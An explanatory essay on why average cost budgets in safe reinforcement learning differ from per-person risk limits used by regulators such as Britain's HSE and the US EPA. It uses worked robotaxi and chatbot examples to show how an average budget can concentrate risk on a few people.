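# Limits on each person's risk and average cost budgets for AI systems that serve many people

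## Two ways to limit the harm a system does

Developers and regulators have two ways to limit the harm from an AI system that serves many people. An average budget caps the expected harm per use, averaged across everyone the system serves. A per-person limit caps the risk that any one person may bear from the system in a year. A system can satisfy either limit while breaking the other. Average budgets are the usual choice in safe reinforcement learning, where researchers train systems by trial and error under safety constraints. Per-person limits come from safety regulation, particularly from bodies such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work activities.

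The choice matters more as a service grows. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Among a billion users, one in 100,000 is 10,000 people. If each of them bore a thousand times the risk of everyone else, with the same amount of use, the average risk would rise by only about 1%.

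### The average budget

A fleet of robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver, is one example. The fleet's *policy* is the learned rule each car uses to choose how to steer and brake, given the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, the traffic lights and the route ahead. An *episode* is one bounded use of the system, here a trip. *Reward* is the number the policy is trained to increase, such as a score for delivering riders promptly. *Cost* is a separate number that measures harm, or the chance of harm, such as 1 for each person injured. The same terms apply to a chatbot. Its episode is a conversation, its policy picks the next reply based on the conversation so far, and its cost might be a grader's rating of how far a reply encourages self-harm.

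Developers keep cost separate from reward because a single score would require them to fix in advance how much an injury counts against minutes saved. A policy could then make up for an injury with enough fast trips. With a separate cost, developers can state the ceiling directly, and the training procedure finds the weight on injuries that keeps the cost within that ceiling.

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of choices. At each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs $c(s_t,a_t)$, each with its own ceiling. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained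 MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. For an episode of $T$ steps and a single cost, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The chosen policy is the one with the highest expected reward among all policies whose expected total cost per episode is at most $d$, the average budget.

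*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the expectation, $\mathbb{E}$, as an average over the state in which an episode starts and the random events during it. For a public service, the starting state includes who is using the system and under what conditions, such as a commuter outside a station at noon or a wheelchair user on an unlit street at night. The average therefore weights each combination of person and situation by how often it occurs, so someone who takes 200 times as many trips as another person has 200 times the weight.

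The cost does not identify the person who suffers it. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022) ran into this gap when they tried to write principles of fairness as constraints. In *SCALES*, they point out that constrained Markov decision processes do not separate the outcomes of different stakeholders, and their own version adds a list of individual rewards, one for each person concerned.

The meaning of $d$ depends on whether the constraint discounts later costs. Many authors, including Kushwaha and colleagues, multiply later costs by a discount factor below 1, as does the more recent *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This is an odd way to count injuries, because with a factor of 0.99 per step, an injury at step 100 counts for about 37% of the same injury at the start. If a car makes one decision a second, step 100 comes less than two minutes into the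 trip. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up the costs of an episode without discounting, which gives $d$ a plain meaning. If the cost is 1 for each death and 0 otherwise, the expected sum is the expected number of deaths per episode. When only one person is at risk, it is that person's chance of dying.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy may meet its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. It proposes a stricter rule that sets a threshold for every action, based on how much of the budget and of the episode remains. Kushwaha and colleagues describe similar constraints that apply at each step, such as a maximum torque for a robot arm and a minimum distance between cars. These rules suit hazards where one unsafe action can cause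 harm, but they do not add up the small risks that the same person faces over many trips.

### Individual risk and the per-person limit

Safety engineers do that adding up. The international standard for major accident hazards on offshore oil and gas installations, which IADC Lexicon's *Individual Risk* reproduces, defines individual risk as "risk to which an individual is exposed during a defined period of time". The period is usually a year and the harm is usually death. Suppose person $i$ has $n_i$ episodes with the system in a year, and in the $k$-th of them the chance of the stated harm is $p_{ik}$. The individual risk is then

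$$R_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n_i} p_{ik},$$

and a per-person limit $L$ requires $R_i \le L$ for every person $i$ separately. It differs from an average budget in three respects.

| | Average budget | Per-person limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of time | One episode | One year |
| Unit counted | Episodes | People |
| Quantifier | Holds on average | Holds for everyone |

The same events can produce rates that differ several-fold depending on whether one counts people or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.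 The two suicide figures use slightly different definitions, and all of these figures measure how common distress is among users rather than harm that ChatGPT does to them. Still, a developer who budgets per message and a regulator who counts people would start from quite different numbers. The share of users would probably be higher over a year, since different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

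A low average risk can hide a higher risk to some people. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the agency decides which risks to allow, puts the yearly risk of death from a gas incident in the 1990s at 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks on their heating systems, and their tenants, often young people, faced a greater risk than the average. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. In the same document, HSE describes a limit that holds for everyone as a "maximum level of risk above which no individual can be exposed".

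A line of algebra connects the two limits. Let the system complete $N$ episodes in a year, and let the cost count every person harmed. The expected harm over the year is then the sum of all the individual risks, and the average budget amounts to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i \le d .$$

So an average budget limits only the sum of the individual risks. It leaves open how that sum is divided among people, which means an optimiser can concentrate risk on a few of them.

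A per-person limit, by contrast, can be met even when the total harm is large. If a million people each bear a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year, a limit set at that level is met for every one of them, but about 100 will die each year. Anyone who wants to know whether a technology does more or less harm overall needs an aggregate figure. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo estimates that over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. This is the right kind of evidence for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it doesn't show how much risk a particular cyclist or daily passenger bears.

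### From risk per episode to risk per year

Suppose two people ask the same chatbot about their medicines, and every conversation has the same chance of a fatal mistake, set here at 1 in 10 million for illustration. One person has 10 conversations a year and the other has 2,000, or five to six a day.

The occasional user's individual risk is 10 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in a million a year. The heavy user's is 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the maximum HSE suggests for a member of the public (1 in 10,000). The system exactly meets an average budget of 1 in 10 million per conversation, both for the two users together and for each alone. It treats them the same, but the heavy user bears 99.5% of their combined risk. To reduce that user's risk to 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to halve the risk of each of their conversations, or the user would have to stop after 1,000 conversations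 a year.

A system can also exceed its average budget while keeping each person's risk low. If everyone had 10 conversations a year, each with a 1 in a million risk of harm, the average would be ten times over budget, but nobody's risk for the year would exceed 1 in 100,000.

Adding up the chances approximates the true probability very closely when harms are rare. The exact probability of suffering a harm at least once in $n$ independent episodes, each with chance $p$, is $1-(1-p)^n$. For the heavy user, the sum gives 2 in 10,000 and the exact formula gives 1.9998 in 10,000. The approximation fails for a harm as frequent as 1 in 1,000 conversations. Over 2,000 conversations the sum would be 2, which is not a valid probability, and the true figure is about 86%. The sum is never below the true probability, so any error overstates the risk.

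The same conversion changes how familiar dangers compare. HSE lists a death rate of 1 in 185,000 operations for surgical anaesthesia and 1 in 116,000 flights for hang-gliding, less than a twofold difference. If hang-gliders fly about 50 times a year, as HSE's figure assumes, their annual risk is roughly 1 in 2,300, about 80 times the risk of a patient who has one operation.

People use AI services unevenly enough for this to matter. One San Francisco passenger had taken 427 Waymo trips in 2025 before the year ended, according to Supercar Blondie's *Mystery rider has spent nearly 8 entire days in a Waymo* (2025). Waymo's *The stats are in*, a year-end email to another customer, placed that rider in the top 15% with 19 trips. If every trip were equally risky, the first passenger would have borne more than 22 times the second one's risk, even though both were heavy users. Trip counts are only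 a rough measure of risk, since longer trips expose passengers for longer.

A conversion also requires a cost that measures the stated harm. Developers often use a stand-in that is easier to learn from because it occurs more frequently. Suppose the cost is 1 for every close pass, the average trip has 0.02 close passes, and one close pass in 200,000 kills someone. The expected number of deaths per trip is then 1 in 10 million. The fraction of close passes that kill someone needs separate evidence, and it differs between people, because a close pass that only startles another driver may kill a cyclist.

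The cyclist shows that the people at risk need not be users. HSE expects companies to count the danger to the public, including the community around a site, as well as to their own workers. Robotaxis expose the public to risk even when there is no customer in the car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from the state regulator's data that 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. A developer who defines an episode as a ride with a passenger would leave those roughly 16 million miles out of the average budget.

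For a pedestrian, the episodes in $R_i$ are the times a car comes close enough to hurt them. If 500 robotaxis pass a crossing guard during each shift, the guard has 100,000 encounters in a year of 200 working days. At a one in a billion chance of death per encounter, the guard's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. The company can count a passenger's trips from its booking records, but those records don't include the guard's encounters.

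## How regulators limit the risk to any one person

Britain's limits on individual risk came out of a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk for workers and the public. In response, HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after another inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. In 2001 HSE extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people*.

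### Three figures for the yearly risk of death

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It treats a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, so HSE does not usually press for more precautions. A risk in the middle region is tolerable, which means that people put up with it for the sake of a benefit and expect someone to keep it under control. Employers also have a legal duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

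HSE puts a number on each boundary, for one person's risk of death in a year.

| Boundary | Yearly risk of death | A risk of similar size, according to HSE in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers above this level | 1 in 1,000 | Work in the riskier jobs of risky industries, such as mining |
| Unacceptable for the public above this level | 1 in 10,000 | Dying in a traffic accident |
| Broadly acceptable for everyone below this level | 1 in 1,000,000 | Electrocution at home |

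HSE based the two ceilings on comparisons with risks that people already faced. In the nuclear document, it estimated that a risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Face workers in mines, roofers and offshore oil workers were near that level, and only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, were above it. HSE then argued that the ceiling for the public should be at least ten times lower.

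This is a weak basis for a moral limit, because miners may put up with a risk that no one should ask them to take. The comparisons also go out of date. According to HSE's 2001 document, the yearly risk of dying in a road accident had fallen to 1 in 16,800 by 1999, but the ceiling for the public stayed at 1 in 10,000.

A better argument for 1 in a million is that it adds little to the risk people already face. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra 1 in a million raises it by one part in 10,000. HSE adds that electricity, which carries a risk of about 1 in a million, saves many more lives than it takes.

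Workers have a higher limit than the public because they know about the risks of their job, have some choice about taking them, and get paid. People who live near a nuclear plant have no such choice, and some of them, such as children, may be unusually susceptible to harm.

Users of an AI service fall between the two groups. A robotaxi passenger chooses to ride and benefits from the trip, although few passengers could know the risk, while a pedestrian has no say in whether the cars are there. HSE's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 is for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", which fits the pedestrian better than the passenger. Applying it to chatbot users means using it outside the setting it was made for.

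The nuclear document also applies the public ceiling to each large plant separately. Someone who lives near three plants could therefore face a total risk of up to 3 in 10,000 a year without any operator exceeding its limit. Risks would add up in the same way for a person who uses several chatbots and walks past the cars of two robotaxi companies, if each company had its own limit.

### Why the limits "rarely bite"

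HSE calls these numbers "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense" and leaves room to adapt them to public concerns. In the Hinkley Point case, the inspector, Michael Barnes, wanted a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the most anyone should tolerate from any large industrial plant, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations because a new station could achieve it.

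HSE admits in the 2001 document that the limits "rarely bite" in practice. Hazards that bring anyone close to a limit usually cause public alarm first, and the alarm influences the decision more than the limit does. HSE also based the limits on the activities that are hardest to control, so the risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 for workers in agriculture, forestry and related trades, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,438 in construction.

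Those rates are weaker evidence than they look, because they are averages over whole industries and the limit applies to each individual. If a twentieth of farm workers had suffered half of the deaths, their risk would have been ten times the average, or about 1 in 1,300, which is only just within the limit.

HSE had already run into the problem with averages at Hinkley Point, where Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to adopt this as a standard of tolerability because the average depends on which workers one counts. Suppose 100 maintenance workers each bear a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 900 office staff bear almost none. The average for the site is about 1 in 10,000, half of Barnes's limit, but the average for the maintenance workers is five times the limit. Hiring more office staff would lower the site's average without making anyone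 safer. Similarly, a large volume of harmless conversations lowers a chatbot's average cost without making the harmful ones any less harmful.

Regulators must also translate a ceiling on probability into something an inspector can measure, which for radiation is the dose in millisieverts (mSv). HSE estimated in 1992 that each mSv adds 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of a fatal cancer, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to 20 mSv. British safety authorities had recently adopted 20 mSv as the yearly limit for workers, although the legal maximum was still 50 mSv. They lowered the limit because new research had changed the estimates of how much harm radiation does, while HSE's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 stayed the same.

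### A ceiling for everyone, or benefits against costs

HSE's framework combines two ways of deciding how much safety is enough. An equity-based criterion assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which in practice usually becomes a ceiling on individual risk. A utility-based criterion compares the benefits of a precaution with its cost, both measured in money. HSE also describes a technology-based criterion, which calls for state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE objects that this would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

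To weigh deaths against costs, HSE used a value of about £1 million for each death prevented, in 2001 prices. The figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk: £10 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 is equivalent to £1 million for one expected death. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ a year and lowers the yearly risk of person $i$ by $\Delta R_i$. With $V$ as the value of preventing a death, the precaution passes a simple utility-based test if

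$$V\sum_i \Delta R_i \ge C .$$

As with an average budget, the result depends only on the sum over people. It doesn't matter whose risk falls or how high that person's risk was to begin with.

A ceiling on individual risk can require a measure that the utility-based test rejects. Suppose a worker faces a 1 in 500 risk of death each year, and a machine guard costing £50,000 a year would halve it. The guard would prevent 0.001 deaths a year, a benefit valued at £1,000, so it fails the utility-based test. The same money might reduce the yearly risk of 5,000 other people by 1 in 100,000 each, which would prevent 0.05 deaths, or 50 times as many. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would still require the employer to install the guard or end the job.

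HSE reports objections to both criteria. Critics of ceilings argue that they often force regulators to base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. They say the resulting estimates are systematically too high, which alarms the public or makes companies pay far too much for the safety they get. HSE notes that some people object to the utility-based test because they consider certain hazards morally unacceptable whatever the benefit. HSE's own main complaint is that the test sets no upper bound on risk, so it would allow a person to face any level of risk if the benefit were large enough or the precaution expensive enough.

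The framework uses each criterion where the objections to it are weakest. Risks above the ceiling are unacceptable whatever their benefits, though HSE allows some exceptions, such as letting emergency crews exceed the ceiling for a short time to save lives. Below the ceiling, where nobody's risk is extreme, costs and benefits mostly decide how much further to reduce risk, with a deliberate bias towards safety. Good industry practice is the starting point throughout.

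In the terms of constrained optimisation, this is a per-person limit with a price on the remaining risk.

### The gas example

In the 1990s, the average risk of death from gas was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, already below the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. Based on that average alone, HSE would have had little reason to act.

Great Britain had about 57 million people at the time, so the rate amounts to roughly 38 deaths a year. HSE gives no separate figure for the tenants of landlords who skipped safety checks, but their risk could have been far above the average. If half of the deaths, 19 a year, had occurred among these tenants, their risk would have exceeded 1 in 10,000 as long as they numbered fewer than 190,000, or 1 in 300 people.

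HSE did act, but it justified this by saying that "societal concerns" overrode the average, not by saying that the tenants were over the ceiling. HSE uses this term for public worries that go beyond the size of any one person's risk, such as unfairness to the vulnerable or many deaths in one accident. The intervention therefore depended on people noticing the problem and objecting. An estimate of the risk to someone who sleeps next to an unchecked gas heater would have given HSE a more direct reason to act.

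HSE makes the same point in the nuclear document, using hang-gliding as an example. It writes that quoting a national average risk of 1 in 20 million would be meaningless, because the risk that matters is the risk to people who go hang-gliding.

### The hypothetical person

To apply a ceiling, a regulator needs to know whose risk to calculate. HSE usually uses a hypothetical person rather than a real one, described as being "in some fixed relation to the hazard", such as the person most exposed to it or someone who lives at a certain spot. For chemicals at work, the hypothetical person is often in good health and works exactly 40 hours a week.

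HSE gives three reasons for this choice. British courts have held that a risk exists as soon as there is a possibility of danger, so a regulator need not wait until somebody is exposed. Assessing every real person would also take enormous effort, because age, health and abilities all change the risk. Finally, it would be hard to extract anything useful from all those assessments, whereas a described person gives everyone else a point of comparison. For example, a neighbour who spends more time near the plant than the person in the assessment can see that the conclusion may not cover them.

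The assessment fixes the length of exposure in advance, which also stops an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing workers before any of them has done it for long.

One hypothetical person is rarely enough, since harm can reach people by different routes. For radiation from a nuclear site, HSE suggests three:

- a child who is always at home in the nearest house, for radiation that comes directly from the plant;
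- someone who eats the largest plausible amount of the local food that the plant's discharges affect most;
- someone who stays at the worst spot throughout an accidental release, in the worst weather.

The child might eat nothing grown locally, and the person who eats a lot of local food might live miles away, so a plant could be safe for one of them and dangerous for the other.

The logic can be written as a condition. Let $H$ be the set of hypothetical people and $R_h$ the yearly risk to each. The regulator checks that

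$$\max_{h\in H} R_h \le L ,$$

where $L$ is the ceiling. This guarantees the limit for everybody only if each real person bears no more risk than at least one member of $H$. HSE therefore expects a second step, in which companies check whether the people actually at risk fit the profiles, and strengthen the precautions if they don't. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE mentions workers who are colour-blind or cannot read the instructions.

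The method overstates the danger if the profiles are extreme. HSE concedes that even people who live quite near a nuclear station face a much lower risk from an accident than the hypothetical person most at risk, because real people move around and the authorities would help to protect them in an emergency. The method can also understate the danger if the list of profiles is too short and leaves out someone at higher risk.

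An AI developer would face the same choice of profiles. For a robotaxi fleet, the profiles might include a daily passenger, a crossing guard on a busy route and a wheelchair user who crosses unlit streets at night. For a chatbot, they might include a person who asks about medicines 2,000 times a year and a teenager who has only 20 conversations, all during a mental health crisis. As the teenager's case shows, the person most at risk may not be the heaviest user. Developers could simulate users who fit each profile.

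### The US benzene rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) paired a ceiling on risk for the most exposed person with a goal for everyone else. The rule covered benzene, which causes leukaemia, from several kinds of industrial source. A federal court had ruled in 1987 that the agency must first decide what risk is acceptable on health grounds alone, and could consider cost and feasibility only when deciding how much further to reduce the risk.

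In the first step, EPA capped the cancer risk at about 1 in 10,000 for a hypothetical person, in HSE's sense, who breathes the highest estimated concentration of a pollutant near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. In the second step, EPA tries to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million.

Both are lifetime risks. Spread evenly over 70 years, 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 700,000 a year, and 1 in a million becomes 1 in 70 million a year. HSE's public ceiling is 1 in 10,000 every year, which adds up to about 1 in 143 over 70 years. EPA's ceiling is about 70 times stricter and is close to the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The difference is even larger because EPA counts cancers that patients survive and deliberately uses estimates that are likely to be too high. However, EPA's figure covers a pollutant from one type of source, while HSE's covers all the ways a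 large plant might kill someone.

EPA first considered simpler rules. One would have set a total budget, accepting any type of source that caused no more than one case of cancer a year nationwide. Two others would have limited only the most exposed person's risk, to either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. EPA decided that any single measure left out too much, and chose to consider the highest individual risk together with the total number of cases and the spread of risk across the population.

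EPA's estimates for leaking equipment show how the simpler rules could conflict. The estimated total was 0.2 cases a year across the country, well within a total budget of one, but the most exposed person's lifetime risk was 6 in 10,000, six times the ceiling. EPA left the existing controls in place because new information indicated that real emissions were substantially lower than estimated and that the risk was probably close to the ceiling.

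EPA calls the ceiling a benchmark, not "a rigid line", and applied it flexibly to plants that recover by-products from making coke, a fuel for steelmaking. Without new controls, the most exposed person near such a plant had a lifetime risk of 7 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's limit for the public. EPA's standards cut the lifetime risk to 2 in 10,000. This was twice the benchmark, but EPA accepted it because it believed the estimate was too high. It expected the remaining risk to fall as follows.

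| Lifetime risk of cancer | People | Expected cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | About 100 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 300,000 | 0.01 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 70 million | 0.04 |

About 80% of the expected cases are in the last row, among people whose individual risk is tiny. Lowering the ceiling to protect the 100 people at highest risk would barely change the total, so a regulator who looked only at the total would have almost no reason to notice them. EPA rejected the next stricter level of control, which would have cost an extra $6 million a year, or roughly $300 million for each case avoided, and would not have lowered the highest individual risk.

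### Limits attached to a place

Regulators can also attach the limit to a location. In the Netherlands, the "location-based risk" of an industrial site is the yearly chance that an accident with hazardous substances would kill an unprotected person who stayed at a given point all year. Dutch law limits this risk to 1 in a million for homes and other vulnerable buildings. Planners can draw the limit as a line on a map before anyone lives in the area.

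HSE uses a similar method when it advises on new housing near chemical plants, but with two thresholds instead of one. It advises against most housing where the hypothetical resident's risk of death is above 10 in a million a year, and raises no safety objection where the risk is below 1 in a million. Between the two, it considers the size of the development, how vulnerable the residents are and how long they would be at risk. The upper threshold is a tenth of the general limit for the public, partly because refusing permission for a new estate costs much less than making an existing one safe.

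A map like this could work for robotaxis, whose danger to pedestrians depends on the street, but it has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot.

### Changes since

When Congress rewrote the relevant part of the Clean Air Act in 1990, it expressly preserved the interpretation EPA had used in its 1989 benzene rule. The Netherlands also kept its limit of 1 in a million in its new environment and planning law, which took effect in 2024.

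Britain still uses the general figures from 2001, and HSE's guidance for inspectors still referred to the 2001 document in late 2024. The pressure for change has come from the nuclear industry, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now oversees in place of HSE. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) still centred on the tolerability framework. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* criticised an "overly conservative" culture and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define what risk is tolerable. In March 2026, ministers told the UK Parliament that an expert panel would review how regulators interpret the framework for nuclear sites, without reducing protection for workers or the public.

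ONR (2026), a draft from July 2026, proposes relaxing the lower end. Inspectors should not seek further improvements once the yearly dose to people outside a site is below 0.1 mSv, up from 0.02 mSv. At HSE's 1992 rate of 5 fatal cancers per 100,000 people for each mSv, 0.02 mSv corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in a million and 0.1 mSv to 1 in 200,000. ONR bases the change on the doses that occur around real sites and on how accurately they can be measured. The draft contains no new figure for the ceilings of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

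Those ceilings could still change. ONR intends to publish its final principles by the end of 2026 and to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings. But the government's work on the definitions of risk was more than 90 days behind schedule at the end of September, according to an analysis by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

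## What an average budget allows, and where an optimiser spends it

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends keeping the number of people exposed to radiation, and the size of their doses, as low as reasonably achievable. It also recommends restricting the dose or risk to each person, partly to avoid "severely inequitable outcomes" of that optimisation, in which a few people fare badly. Training a policy under an average budget can have similar outcomes, as an invented service with round numbers shows.

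A chatbot answers questions about medicines for 1,000,000 people, each of whom has 100 conversations a year. Its developer sets a total budget of 2 deaths a year, which is a ceiling on the expected harm summed over all users. This allows a mean yearly risk of 2 in a million per person, or an average budget of 2 in 100 million ($2\times10^{-8}$) per conversation. The per-person limit $L$ is HSE's ceiling for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year. The mean is 50 times lower than this limit, so the service looks safe.

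### What the average guarantees

Two expected deaths are enough to put 20,000 people at a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, provided that everyone else bears no risk at all. They are not enough for 20,001 people, whose risks alone would add up to more than 2. This is a case of Markov's inequality. For $M$ people with a mean risk of $\bar R$,

$$\frac{\text{number of people with } R_i \ge L}{M} \;\le\; \frac{\bar R}{L} .$$

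Here the right-hand side is 2 in a million divided by 1 in 10,000, which is 2%, so the average budget guarantees that at least 98% of people are below the limit. It guarantees less about how far above it the others are.

| Yearly risk of death | Most people who can bear it within the budget |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 |
| Certain death | 2 |

As the last row shows, even a chatbot that was sure to kill two particular people and harmless to the other 999,998 would be within budget.

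To keep everyone within the limit using the average alone, the developer would have to allow for one person bearing all the risk. The total budget could then be no larger than $L$, and the average no larger than $L/M$, which is 1 in 10 billion ($10^{-10}$). The whole service could cause at most one expected death every 10,000 years. This budget is 20,000 times stricter than 2 deaths a year, and nobody could check compliance by counting deaths.

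A developer can use a looser budget if it can show that the risk is not too concentrated. If it shows that nobody bears more than $k$ times the mean risk, a mean of $L/k$ keeps everyone's risk at or below $L$. In the invented service, the existing budget would protect everyone if $k$ were 50 or less. If everyone bore the same risk, the mean could be as high as $L$.

### Costs below zero

These bounds hold only if costs cannot be negative. A count of deaths meets that condition, but the scores that developers use to train language models may not. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a common set-up in which a response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less, and the average cost must not exceed zero. Very safe responses to some prompts can then make up for unsafe responses to others, a problem the paper calls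 "safety compensation".

Suppose half of a chatbot's responses are safe and score −1, and half are unsafe and score +1. The average is zero, so the chatbot still meets the constraint. If the lowest possible score were zero, an average of zero would require every response to be safe. Developers can restore Markov's bound by counting every negative score as zero before averaging. The same problem arises if a developer subtracts the lives a service saves from the deaths it causes, since enough lives saved in one group could offset any number of deaths in another.

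### Where the optimum puts the risk

Markov's inequality describes the worst case, and a policy could meet the budget while staying far from it. Whether training tends to concentrate risk on a few people depends on where taking risks increases reward the most.

Suppose that in each conversation the chatbot either gives detailed advice or refers the person to a doctor. A referral earns no reward and adds no risk. Let $x_i$ be the share of person $i$'s conversations that contain detailed advice. If all of them did, they would earn a reward of $r_i$ over the year and expose the person to a yearly risk of death of $c_i$. With a total budget of $D$, the developer's problem is

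$$\max_{x}\; \sum_i r_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le D, \qquad 0 \le x_i \le 1 .$$

This is the fractional knapsack problem, and George Dantzig published the solution in 1957. The solution is to rank people by $r_i/c_i$, the reward per unit of risk, and give detailed advice from the top of the ranking down until the budget runs out. No other division can do better, because moving a unit of risk from someone with a low ratio to someone with a higher one raises the total reward without changing the total risk.

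The same rule applies when nobody knows the costs in advance. Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, prove that the best policy ranks people by expected benefit divided by expected cost, given what the decision-maker can observe about them. In their example, a hospital is short of intensive care beds. Admission raises one type of patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but they stay for 20 days. It raises another type's chance by 5 points, and they stay for 5 days. The hospital saves twice as many lives by admitting the second type. The paper also proves that the best policy spends the whole budget, unless there is enough to treat everyone who would benefit.

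In the invented service, the cost is a risk of death instead of days in bed. The users fall into two groups, A and B. Group B might be people with several serious illnesses, for whom detailed advice is both more useful and more dangerous.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Reward per person for a year of detailed advice | 1 | 40 |
| Yearly risk of death from that advice | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
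| Reward per expected death | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Group B comes first in the ranking. Giving all of its members detailed advice causes 10,000 × 1/5,000 = 2 expected deaths, which is the whole budget, and earns a reward of 400,000. Each member bears a risk twice the per-person limit. The chatbot always refers group A to a doctor, so group B, which is 1% of the users, bears all of the risk.

Training can reach this result without any explicit ranking. A common method, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe, subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. The penalty per unit, called the *multiplier*, rises for as long as the policy is over budget. When the multiplier is zero, everyone gets detailed advice and the service causes 11.9 expected deaths a year. Once it passes 100,000 per expected death, the penalty for advising group A exceeds the reward, so the policy stops advising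 that group. Expected deaths drop to 2 a year, which is within budget, so the multiplier stops rising. It would have to pass 200,000 before the policy stopped advising group B.

The example ignores how one action changes the situations that follow. Kushwaha and colleagues show that a constrained Markov decision process, which accounts for this, is also a linear programme when it has finitely many states and actions. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the reward and the cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies, as in the example.

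An average budget also makes the service one person gets depend on who else uses it. If group B did not exist, the budget would cover detailed advice in about 20% of group A's conversations, but with group B present, it covers none. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues described this as a basic difference between decision processes with and without constraints in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020). Without constraints, the best policy is best from every starting point, but with constraints, it is only guaranteed to be best for the whole mix of starting points.

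The all-or-nothing result depends on assuming that each extra piece of advice is worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that the reward grows with the square root of $x_i$, so that the first quarter of the advice earns half of the reward. The optimum then gives detailed advice in about 45% of group B's conversations and 11% of group A's. Each member of group B bears a risk of about 1 in 11,000, still 80 times the risk to a member of group A, and group B suffers 45% of the expected deaths. The average budget happens to keep everyone within the limit in this case, but a slightly larger budget would not.

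### Stricter budgets

A developer who noticed the problem might try to solve it by lowering the total budget. If the budget fell to 1 expected death, the policy could halve the advice to each member of group B, which would bring them all down to the limit. Or it could give 5,000 of them full advice, at twice the limit, and the other 5,000 none. Both options earn 200,000, so the optimisation does not favour either.

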